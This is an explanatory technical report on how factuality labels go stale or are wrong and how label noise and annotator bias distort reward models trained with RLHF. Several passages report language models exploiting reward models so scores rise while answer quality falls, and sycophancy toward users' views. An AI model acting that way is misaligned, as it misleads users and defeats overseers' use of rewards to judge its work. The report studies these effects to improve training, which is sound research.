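The evidence can also change while the world stays the same. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, a 2025 study of which questions have lasting answers, gives the example of the largest known star, a record that astronomers recently revised. The claim that the previous record holder was the largest *known* star became false with the new measurement, but the claim that it was the largest star had been false all along, although no annotator could have found that out.

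A source can also publish a correction, for example when an encyclopedia fixes a birth year that an annotator had copied from it. Other labels are wrong from the start. Zhang, He and colleagues point out in *SearchGym* (2026) that one widely used training set gives the name of the monkey in *The Lion King* as Kwaheri, when the right answer is Rafiki.

The table shows what each case means for a claim that an annotator originally labelled "true":

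| What happened | Correct label for the original date | Correct label for today | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world changed | True | False | Other claims about the same event |
| The evidence changed | False | False | Other labels based on the older evidence |
| The source issued a correction | False | False | Other labels taken from that source |
| The label was wrong from the start | False | False | The annotator's other labels and the instructions |

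Labels for faithfulness to a source stay correct for longer. A 2020 article that calls China the most populous country will always support that claim, so a label that says the claim is faithful to the article will stay correct. But if the label refers to a web page instead of a saved copy, it can become wrong when someone edits the page.

### How many gold answers go out of date

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how outdated the gold answers in five popular factuality benchmarks had become. A language model first picked out the time-sensitive questions, which have a checkable answer that can change. In a test on 150 questions, it missed none that human annotators considered time-sensitive, but about one in six of the questions it flagged had an answer that doesn't change.

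On July 18 and 19, 2025, software searched for the current answer to each time-sensitive question, starting with Wikipedia and then trying the wider web. Eight language models answered the same questions, and another model judged whether any two answers stated the same fact. For $N$ time-sensitive questions, let $y_i$ be the gold answer to question $i$, $y_i^*$ the answer found by the search, and $\hat{y}_i$ the answer of the model under test. Jiang and colleagues define two measures:

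$$\text{drift score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \neq y_i^*\,]$$

$$\text{misleading rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\,\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_i \neq y_i\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The drift score is the share of gold answers that no longer match the current answer. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer but the benchmark marks it wrong.

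| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2% to 19.9% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6% to 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5% to 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1% to 23.1% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5% to 22.5% |

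Both measures cover only the time-sensitive questions, so the effect on a whole benchmark is smaller. About 7% of all TruthfulQA questions had an outdated answer by this measure, and outdated answers lowered the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, the model with the highest rate, by about 4.5 points. The eight models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models know more recent facts, so they would probably lose more points.

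Outdated gold answers also give models undeserved credit, which the misleading rate doesn't measure. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B matched the current answer but not the gold answer on 7.6% of the time-sensitive questions, and the gold answer but not the current one on 20%. In training, such labels would reward the model for outdated facts more often than they penalised it for current ones.

The drift score counts every mismatch as drift, including those caused by wrong search results or by gold answers that were wrong from the start. Annotators checked 105 of the retrieved answers and judged 89.5% of them accurate, with a kappa of about 0.6. If the inaccurate ones never match the gold answer, around 10% of gold answers that are still correct will look outdated. SelfAware's drift score of 28.3% would then correspond to a real drift of about 20%.

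A more serious problem is that the drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions contradict other results in the paper. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini matched the retrieved answer on 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions. On 17.1% (the misleading rate), it matched the retrieved answer but not the gold one, so it matched both on 60.7%. The retrieved and gold answers must be the same on those questions, so the drift score can't be higher than 39.3%.

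BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so when the gold and retrieved answers conflict, a model that answers yes or no matches exactly one of them. Counting the questions on which a model matched only one gives a drift of 26% to 30% across the eight models. For Natural Questions, the same calculation with GPT-4o-mini's answers gives a drift of at least 35%, more than the published 24.2%. Mistakes by the judging model could explain some of that gap, but it agreed with human judgements 97% of the time.

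Both published scores also match, to two decimal places, another model's accuracy against the retrieved answers on the same benchmark (Qwen2.5-14B, 63.78% and 24.19%), which suggests a copying error. The general finding still holds because the other three scores are consistent with the rest of the results, but BoolQ's 63.8% is unreliable.

### How often to re-check labels

If correct labels go stale at a constant rate $\lambda$, the stale share after $t$ years is

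$$S(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

so a measured share gives the rate, $\lambda = -\ln(1-S)/t$. A developer who tolerates a stale share of at most $s$ should then re-check the labels after

$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-s)}{\lambda}$$

For Natural Questions, the published score of 24.2% after six years gives a rate of about 4.6% a year. At that rate, 5% of the time-sensitive labels are stale after 13 months. The table gives the results for all five benchmarks, with extra rows for the two doubtful scores:

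| Benchmark | Age in years | Outdated share | Rate per year | Months until 5% are stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8.0 | 37.1% | 5.8% | 11 |
| BoolQ, published | 6.2 | 63.8% | 16% | 4 |
| BoolQ, recalculated | 6.2 | 28% | 5.3% | 12 |
| Natural Questions, published | 6.0 | 24.2% | 4.6% | 13 |
| Natural Questions, recalculated minimum | 6.0 | 35.1% | 7.2% | 9 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.2 | 36.9% | 14% | 4 |
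| SelfAware | 2.0 | 28.3% | 17% | 4 |

A limit on stale labels across the whole dataset allows longer intervals between re-checks, because most claims don't change. If a share $v$ of the claims is time-sensitive, $s/v$ replaces $s$ in the formula. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 claims are time-sensitive and the developer accepts 1% stale labels overall, which is 10% of the time-sensitive ones. At 4.6% a year, the developer has to re-check those 1,000 claims every 27 months, or about 440 claims a year. At 16% a year, the developer has to re-check them every 8 months, or about 1,560 a year. At $7.50 per claim, the price in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, re-checking costs roughly $3,300 or $11,700 a year.

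Assuming a constant rate is wrong in several ways, most importantly because claims differ in how fast they change, and the volatile ones go stale first. Suppose half the claims change at a rate of 100% a year and half at 2%. After six years, 56% of the labels are stale. Fitting a constant rate to that figure gives 13.5% a year, which implies that 13% of the labels were stale after the first year, when the real figure is 33%. A rate estimated from an old benchmark therefore underestimates how quickly new labels go stale.

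This may partly explain why the two newest benchmarks in the table have high rates. Search errors also contribute, because they add about as much false drift to a new benchmark as to an old one. SelfAware also took questions from older datasets, so its answers are older than its release date suggests.

Many changes also happen on a schedule. Labels about a country's president are reliable for years, until an election can make hundreds of them out of date on a single known day. Other facts change quickly only in some periods. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, call questions about such facts non-stationary. They give the example of the Olympic medal table, which changes by the hour during the Games but not between them.

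An outdated answer can become correct again. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) note in *FreshLLMs* that *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the latest winner when they wrote, so a model with old knowledge could give the correct answer.

These rates describe answers to questions. When claims are labelled instead, "true" labels go out of date faster than "false" ones, and the errors that build up in a dataset are mostly false claims labelled "true". For example, when a country gets a new president, the claim that the old one is in office becomes false, and the claim that the successor is in office becomes true. Claims that name anyone else stay false.

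### Why agreement doesn't reveal stale labels

Two annotators who label a claim in the same week are judging the same state of the world, so a later change can't make them disagree. Vu and colleagues had two people grade the same 100 answers to questions about current facts, and the graders agreed on 99% when only the main answer counted. This is good evidence that the grading rules are clear, but it doesn't measure how long the gold answers stay current.

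When annotators work months apart, stale labels cause disagreement that agreement statistics can't distinguish from annotator error. Suppose two annotators each make independent errors on 5% of true-or-false claims. If they work in the same week, they disagree on 9.5% of the claims. If the correct label changes for 10% of the claims between their sessions, they disagree on 17.6%. From that disagreement, the usual formula for a balanced set of claims gives an error rate of 9.8%, almost twice the real 5%.

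Annotators' standards can also shift over time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) calls this labeler drift. To check for it, the researchers put comparisons between the same two kinds of summary into most batches and tracked how often workers preferred one kind. That rate stayed roughly constant.

A factuality project can do something similar with claims that can't change, such as the year a treaty was signed. If both annotators label these control claims too, disagreement on them comes from mistakes and shifting standards alone. In the example, they would disagree on 9.5% of the control claims and 17.6% of the time-sensitive ones. The share of claims whose label changed is then

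$$\frac{0.176 - 0.095}{1 - 2 \times 0.095} = 0.10$$

This works only if the control claims are as hard as the time-sensitive ones, and it doesn't show which labels are stale.

### Relabelling for two dates

To find out which labels are stale, a reviewer can label each claim twice, as of the original date and as of today. Suppose reviewers do this for 500 time-sensitive claims that annotators labelled a year ago:

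| Original label, judged for the original date | Original label, judged for today | Claims | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 440 | Nothing |
| Right | Wrong | 35 | The label went stale |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | The label was wrong from the start |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | A change in the world hid a mistake |

Reviewers who checked the labels only against today's facts would find 55 wrong and might conclude that the annotators had an error rate of 11%. The annotators got 25 wrong at the time of labelling, or 5%. Of the 475 labels that were right, 35 (7.4%) went stale within a year. With a sample of this size, the true share that goes stale in a year could be from about 5% to 10%, so the developer would need to re-check the labels every 6 to 11 months to keep the stale share below 5%.

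The same reviewer should judge a claim for both dates. With two reviewers, a difference between the labels could come from one reviewer's mistake rather than a change in the fact.

Judging whether a claim was true on a past date is hard because a search today returns today's pages. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) instruct reviewers to first establish which date a question refers to, and to read words like "current" as of the date in the benchmark's records instead of the day of the review. Reviewers then separate the date of an event from the publication and update dates of pages about it, since a newer page may describe an older event.

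Hu and colleagues applied these instructions to 144 questions that two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had answered incorrectly. The questions came from three existing benchmarks and all concerned fast-changing facts. Of the annotation errors that the reviewers found, 76% were answers that had changed, and another 10% were answers that the recorded source page no longer supported. A dataset of facts that change more slowly would have a lower proportion of stale answers.

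The date convention may also have created some of the errors. For most questions, models had to answer as of the end of a given year, so an answer recorded in June could be outdated by December.

Checking a label against the facts at the time of labelling and at the time of review shows whether it was wrong from the start or became outdated. If it was wrong from the start, the reviewer also has to check what evidence the annotator could have seen, because the label may have fit the evidence available then. This is easy if the project saved the evidence, but often impossible if it saved only a link.

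### Dates, saved evidence and expiry

The simplest precaution is to record a date with every label. "As of July 2020, China was the most populous country" stays true even after the ranking changes. The date must also be included in the reward model's input. Otherwise the model is trained on an undated sentence labelled "true" and learns the outdated fact.

A developer can't tell from a single date how long a fact held. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses databases that store a start and end date for each fact. Its system, TDBench, generates questions from these records, such as which Brazilian president's term ended exactly four months before May 1, 2019 (Michel Temer). Updating the database also updates the answers.

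The dates also let evaluators check a model's explanation. On average, models gave the right answer with a wrong date 21.7% of the time, and labelling only the answer would not reveal this error. However, the method works only for facts that fit in a table, and someone has to keep the table current.

Saving a copy of the evidence requires little more than storage, although copyright can prevent a project from publishing the copies. If a project saved only the link and re-checked the label whenever the page changed, it would probably do many unnecessary checks, because pages change much more often than facts. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimates that even for search queries about timeless facts, the main text of half the pages would change within 22 days. The estimate extrapolates from only a week of observations.

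A better approach is to estimate how soon each answer will change and give its label an expiry date. Vu and colleagues did this for FreshQA, a set of 600 questions written by researchers and freelancers. They sorted the questions into four groups: those whose answers never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year or less, and those based on a false premise. Each question has a date for its next review. They left out questions whose answers change more than once a week because they could not keep those answers up to date.

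Question categories can also go out of date. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise when it was written, but would become a fast-changing question if Musk remarried.

Piryani and colleagues' RecencyQA dataset sorts 4,031 questions into twelve categories by how soon their answers are likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". A language model assigned the categories, which matched the majority view of three graduate students on 76% of the 240 questions checked. When other language models tried to predict the category from the question alone, the best was right 52% of the time and within one category 79% of the time. Such predictions are accurate enough to decide which labels to check first, but a developer who used them to set expiry dates would often be off by months.

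The split between stationary and non-stationary questions is weaker. Piryani and colleagues asked the model for each question's category 13 times and, among the questions they kept, counted those with varying answers as non-stationary. Some of that variation must come from the model's uncertainty about how often the fact changes, even if the frequency is constant.

When a change is scheduled, a developer can set the label to expire on that date. A label about an office-holder can expire on the day the term ends, and one about the latest winner of an annual prize on the day of the next ceremony. Developers still need to check periodically for unscheduled changes, such as deaths and resignations.

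### Question sets that stay current

Researchers have tried several ways to keep time-sensitive test questions up to date. *OKBench* (2025) describes four of the sets in this table:

| Question set | How it deals with changing facts | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingQA | Ties each question to a date in a 14-year news archive | None after publication |
| RealTime QA | Added about 30 questions a week from news quizzes | Weekly selection of questions |
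| FreshQA | Keeps the same questions and revises the answers | Regular review of answers |
| Daily Oracle | Generates forecasting questions from each day's news | None |
| TDBench | Generates questions from dated records | Upkeep of the database |

Updating answers by hand is hard to sustain. RealTime QA's updates stopped because of the cost, according to Kim and colleagues. According to the FreshLLMs GitHub page in October 2024, FreshQA was to be updated weekly, and users were asked to report outdated answers.

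Updating a benchmark's answers also doesn't stop models from answering its old questions from memory. In tests for *LiveNewsBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of FreshQA's questions correctly without searching the web, but only 20.5% of a set based on recent news. Part of the difference arises because many FreshQA questions have answers that never change. But when Hu and colleagues used only multi-step FreshQA questions with fast-changing answers, GPT-5.4 still got 69.4% right from memory. An automatic fact-checker could therefore do well on FreshQA without being able to find current information, so testing that ability requires new questions as well as current answers.

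### Removing changeable claims or looking them up

Removing every time-sensitive claim from the training data avoids stale labels. In the five benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues studied, this would remove between 2% and 20% of the questions. But users ask about prices, laws and office-holders, and a reward model trained without such claims would have to score them by generalizing from claims that never change. Removal makes more sense for a test set such as SimpleQA, where stable answers allow fair comparisons over several years.

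Alternatively, the training system can look facts up when it calculates the reward, so no stored label can go stale. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a model predicts events and software looks up the outcomes at 20:30 the next day. Over five days, the software found no answer on schedule for an average of 35.65% of the questions, and the system discarded those questions. If slow news or unclear outcomes made the answers hard to find, the model gets less practice on those kinds of questions.

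The cost of looking facts up depends on what the system has to check. Zhang, He and colleagues estimate that training a search agent on 30,000 questions, with eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt, takes 720,000 searches and costs more than $500. If each question has one short answer, a reward system needs only one search per question to check all eight attempts, which costs about $20 in total at the same price. If the answers are long and contain ten claims each, the claims differ between attempts, so the system needs 2.4 million searches, costing almost $1,700, for one pass through the questions.

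Looking a fact up doesn't guarantee a current answer either, because outdated pages stay online. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini time-sensitive questions and gave it fixed sets of documents. It answered 70.8% correctly with only the right documents and 64.6% when they added outdated ones. When they also added pages about similar but different questions, and many of those pages were newer than the right document, accuracy fell to 55.6%. A checker that trusts the newest page would make the same kind of mistake.

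Zhang, He and colleagues avoid the problem by training search agents in a fictional world. Software invented about 3,600 people, places and organisations, wrote an encyclopedia page for each, and generated more than 41,000 questions, at a total cost of $50. These facts can't change unless the developers change them. An agent trained mostly in this world averaged 58.6% on seven standard benchmarks of real questions, compared with 54.6% for one trained on the live web. The training methods differed in other ways too, so stable answers may not be the reason for the improvement. Although training in a fictional world can teach a model how to search, it can't teach it which statements about the real world are true.

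### Stale labels in reward-model data

No published study appears to have measured how many labels in a reward model's training data are stale. Some papers use "stale" in a different sense, to describe the reward model itself. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), for example, a reward model becomes stale when the language model's answers no longer resemble those the reward model was trained on, even if no fact has changed.

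The closest evidence is Zhang, He and colleagues' audit of the questions used to train Search-R1, a search agent that learns from rewards for correct answers. They had a language model review questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and it flagged 12.75% as time-sensitive. For instance, the recorded answer for the rank of India's economy is seventh, but the audit gives fourth.

The answer to a time-sensitive question may still be correct. If 24% to 35% of these answers were outdated, in line with the two estimates for Natural Questions, about 3% to 4.5% of all the training answers would be outdated.

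Zhang, He and colleagues blame errors like these for the collapse of Search-R1's performance after about 160 training steps. They didn't retrain it with corrected answers, so this remains a hypothesis. Stale answers are also a less likely cause than the audit suggests, because Search-R1 searches a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. An agent that finds India in seventh place in that copy will match the old answer and get its reward. The labels and the evidence can conflict if they have different dates, for example if a developer keeps the 2018 answers but lets the agent search the live web.

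Preference data may be less sensitive to changes in facts. If two answers both name a president who has since left office, the change doesn't affect which answer is better. A preference becomes outdated only if the answers differ on the fact that changed and the annotator chose between them because of that difference. To measure how often this happens, a developer would need to know when each comparison was made and why the annotator preferred one answer.

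## What wrong labels do to a reward model

A reward model trains on a wrong label just as it does on a correct one, whether the error comes from a slip, a popular myth or a fact that has changed. If the wrong labels are random, the reward model still learns which answers are better but underestimates by how much. If they follow a pattern, such as annotators overlooking errors in confident prose, the reward model learns that pattern too, and training a language model to maximize its scores makes the pattern stronger.

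### Random flips

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. The difference between the rewards is the log-odds of the preference, so a difference of 0 means an even split and a difference of 2.94 means that 95% of choices favour A. Training minimises the average of

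$$L(w,l) = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

over all comparisons, where $w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $l$ is the other one.

Now suppose that a share ε of the labels flip at random. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse this case. A true preference of $p$ appears in the data as

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

For balanced labels, a kappa of 0.60 implies that annotators are right 88.7% of the time, so the error rate ε is 0.113. A true preference of 0.95 then appears in the labels as 0.887 × 0.95 + 0.113 × 0.05, or about 0.85. This lowers the log-odds from 2.94 to 1.72, so even with unlimited data a reward model would learn a reward difference of 1.72.

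The flips shrink the difference without reversing it, because $\tilde p - 0.5 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p-0.5)$. While ε is below 0.5, a preference above one half stays above one half. Large differences shrink the most:

| True preference | True log-odds | Preference in the data | Learned log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.85 | 1.72 |
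| 1.00 | Unlimited | 0.89 | 2.06 |

With this flip rate, one answer's reward can't exceed another's by more than 2.06, so the penalties for a dangerous falsehood and a minor one are closer than they should be.

Random flips also increase the amount of data needed. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of their method is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, $d$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. Compared with no flips, keeping this bound constant takes 1.7 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 0.113 and 25 times as many at 0.4. In a simulation with 300,000 comparisons, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, but the fit was slightly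 looser.

If more than half the labels are wrong, the learned preference reverses. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined two robot-control datasets in which the true reward is known, and human preferences contradicted it in 60% and 55% of comparisons.

### Errors that depend on style

Annotators make more mistakes on some answers than on others. Suppose they compare a true, cautiously worded answer with a false, assertive one. Suppose also that annotators who notice the false statement choose the true answer 95% of the time, while those who miss it do so only 30% of the time because the assertive answer reads better. If a share $d$ of annotators notice, the true answer wins with probability $0.95d + 0.30(1-d)$, which is 82% if four in five notice and 43% if one in five does. The false answer wins more often once fewer than 31% notice. A rate that low is realistic,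 since individual annotators in *Beyond Majority Vote* caught only about a fifth of the errors.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether assertive wording makes errors harder to notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers, whom they told to use Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked a subset themselves. These are the error rates after excluding answers that refused the request:

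| Instruction to the model | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where Hosking and colleagues found the most. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, and with counts this small, the real error rates may not differ much between styles. But even if the answers are about equally accurate, the error rate crowdworkers reported should not fall by two thirds. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

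A related experiment suggests that factual errors don't lower an answer's rating much, even when people notice them. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 answers, and another rated the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating by 0.95 points, and a factual error lowered it by 0.35. Annotators agreed less on factual errors than on any other error type, with an AC1 of 0.64. Hosking and colleagues call this good, but two annotators who flagged 16% of answers at random would get the same value.

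Their evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive is preliminary. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores without RLHF. But the two models also differ in many other ways.

Later research has concentrated on sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews this work. Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues later showed mathematically that training amplifies this preference roughly when, among the answers the model already produces, those that endorse the user's view tend to receive higher rewards. These results support the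 general mechanism but don't test assertive wording.

### How optimisation magnifies a small bias

RLHF usually penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point, with a strength β. As Chowdhury and colleagues show, the model that best satisfies this objective produces answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Training therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards.

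In the example where one annotator in five notices the false statement, 57% of choices favour the false answer, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.28. Suppose the starting model gives the false answer 20% of the time and the true one 80%. The optimal model then gives the false answer 81% of the time with β at 0.1 and 99% of the time with β at 0.05, even though only a narrow majority of the annotators' choices favoured it.

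Random flips do much less damage here. If annotators reliably favour the true answer, the optimal model still almost never gives the false one, even when flips reduce the true answer's advantage from 2.94 to 1.72. Real training runs stop before reaching this optimum, but the language model can still find kinds of answers that were rare in the labelled data and that the reward model overrates. Its reward then rises while the quality of its answers falls.

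Like other errors that annotators share, this bias doesn't show up in agreement statistics, and extra votes don't remove it. Two crowdworkers who each flag 2.2% of the assertive answers must agree on at least 95.6% of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that stressful working conditions could also push annotators' preferences in the same direction, even if they work independently. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no new data.

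### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues derive a loss that cancels random flips on average:

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

$L(l,w)$ is the loss the comparison would have had with the opposite label. A flip swaps the two terms, and averaging over flips gives $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}L$, which equals the loss on the clean label. The method was developed for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it also works for reward models.

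An older alternative, the conservative loss, adds the two terms instead of subtracting them: $(1-\varepsilon)L(w,l) + \varepsilon L(l,w)$. This discourages extreme rewards but shrinks the learned difference further. For the comparison with a true difference of 2.94, the losses lead to these results:

| Loss | Assumed flip rate | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 1.72 |
| Conservative | 0.113 (correct) | 1.21 |
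| Corrected | 0.08 | 2.37 |
| Corrected | 0.113 (correct) | 2.94 |
| Corrected | 0.15 | 6.02 |
| Corrected | 0.16 | Grows without limit |

Assuming too low a label error rate leaves some of the shrinkage in the reward difference. Assuming a rate only a few percentage points too high can make the difference extremely large, so a low estimate is safer when the developer is unsure.

The correction also becomes unstable as ε approaches 0.5. When ε is 0.113, the two terms have weights of 1.15 and 0.15. At 0.49 the weights are 25.5 and 24.5, so the loss is a small difference between two large numbers, and chance variation in the sample dominates it. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, so the denominator is zero.

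Agreement alone isn't enough to estimate the flip rate for preference labels. Annotators will agree on 80% of comparisons if they all prefer the same answer but choose the wrong one by mistake 11.3% of the time, or if they make no mistakes but their preferences split 88.7% to 11.3%. Correcting the second group's labels would treat a real difference in taste as error and make the reward difference unlimited. For factual claims, experts can estimate the error rate directly by checking a sample.

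Correcting true-or-false labels takes two rates instead of a single flip rate $\varepsilon$, because annotators miss false claims more often than they flag true ones. If they catch a share $s$ of false claims and pass a share $t$ of true ones, the denominator $1-2\varepsilon$ becomes $s+t-1$. If annotators catch 20% of false claims and pass 99% of true ones, the denominator is 0.19, the same as for a flip rate of about 0.4. The correction is still possible at that level, but it needs a lot of data.

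When Chowdhury and colleagues randomly flipped labels in film-review and chatbot data, their loss did better than ordinary DPO and the conservative loss. It helps less on data without added flips. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) used it to train three language models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's judgements. Averaged over seven test sets, the resulting models beat those trained with ordinary DPO about 49% of the time, where 50% means no difference.

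Cho and colleagues' own method estimates whether each comparison's label is right, flipped or close to a tie, based on how strongly the model being trained already prefers one answer. It averaged a 60.5% win rate against DPO across all their experiments, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. These estimates stayed stable in their tests, but a model that already favours assertive answers could still treat an annotator who caught a falsehood as mistaken.

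### Keeping the disagreement

With several annotators per comparison, a developer can train on the share $c$ who preferred the first answer instead of the majority's choice:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -c\,\log\sigma(r_1-r_2) - (1-c)\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

If two out of three labelers prefer the first answer, this loss is lowest when the first answer's reward is higher than the second's by ln 2, or about 0.69. A majority label would keep pushing that difference up.

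Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared soft labels with majority labels in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. After training on HelpSteer3, reward models scored 79.4% on RewardBench with soft labels and 77.7% with majority labels. After training on MultiPref, soft labels did worse, at 71.7% against 75.9%. Soft labels had a clearer advantage when the MultiPref reward models were used to train a language model. With majority labels, the quality of the language model's answers soon fell as it learned to exploit the reward model. Quality was measured with another reward model, so this result depends on how accurate that model is.

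Soft labels have a limitation: a difference of 0.69 could mean that one answer is slightly better or that annotators disagree strongly about a large difference. Some reward models therefore predict a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine both quantities, since doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by also labelling whether each answer exceeds a low quality threshold $\tau_1$ and a high one $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores of the two probabilities, then

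$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding the lower one and a 16% chance of exceeding the higher one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

Accuracy on RewardBench after training on MultiPref rose to 80.4% with threshold labels based on ratings from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy was 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% for soft labels alone. The threshold labels add information from another model, so the gain on RewardBench isn't evidence that predicting a variance helps by itself.

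In their tests, Fang and colleagues selected better answers when they used a conservative estimate of each answer's reward, such as the mean minus one standard deviation. This penalises answers that annotators disagree about, but it does not protect against a falsehood that nearly everyone misses, because the annotators agree about it and the predicted variance is low.

A normal distribution also can't represent annotators who split into two opposing groups. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model instead assigns a probability to every rating on a scale. If half the annotators would rate an answer 2 and half would rate it 8, the model can give both ratings a high probability, while a single score would be near 5.

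### Using the strength of a preference

Annotators for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 recorded how much better one answer was. Developers have used this information by multiplying the loss for strong preferences by a fixed number, or by assigning a fixed probability such as 0.95 to the strongest. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between the grades from the data instead. For a reward difference $x$ and boundaries $\zeta_k$, the probability of grade $k$ in favour of the first answer is

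$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-x) - \sigma(\zeta_k-x)$$

Suppose "better" begins at a difference of 1.5 and "much better" at 3. For a pair with a difference of 1.5, the model assigns probability 0.32 to "better" and 0.18 to "much better". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's grade.

The symmetric version of this method had the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of dataset and base model. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 0.843, compared with 0.802 for the best fixed-number method. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average reward gap on its mistakes was 87% smaller than with the ordinary loss. Some of that reduction may be an artefact, because the scale of rewards is arbitrary and their method includes a penalty that keeps the boundaries, and probably the rewards, small.

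They also tested the effect of wrong labels by replacing grades at random. Replacing 25% left the benchmark score about the same, and performance declined gradually beyond that. Three of the seven possible grades favour the opposite answer, so replacing 25% reverses about 11% of preferences, close to the flip rate of 0.113 in the earlier example.

### Estimating noise and filtering it out

Filtering removes suspicious labels instead of changing the loss. To decide how many to remove, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the noise in five public datasets. They used Cleanlab, software that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions:

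| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These percentages measure how predictable the labels are, not how many are wrong. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred, while Pan and colleagues train models that score one answer at a time. A mediocre answer can beat a bad one and lose to a good one, so its label is hard to predict even if every annotator was right. This may explain much of the gap between these two datasets and the others.

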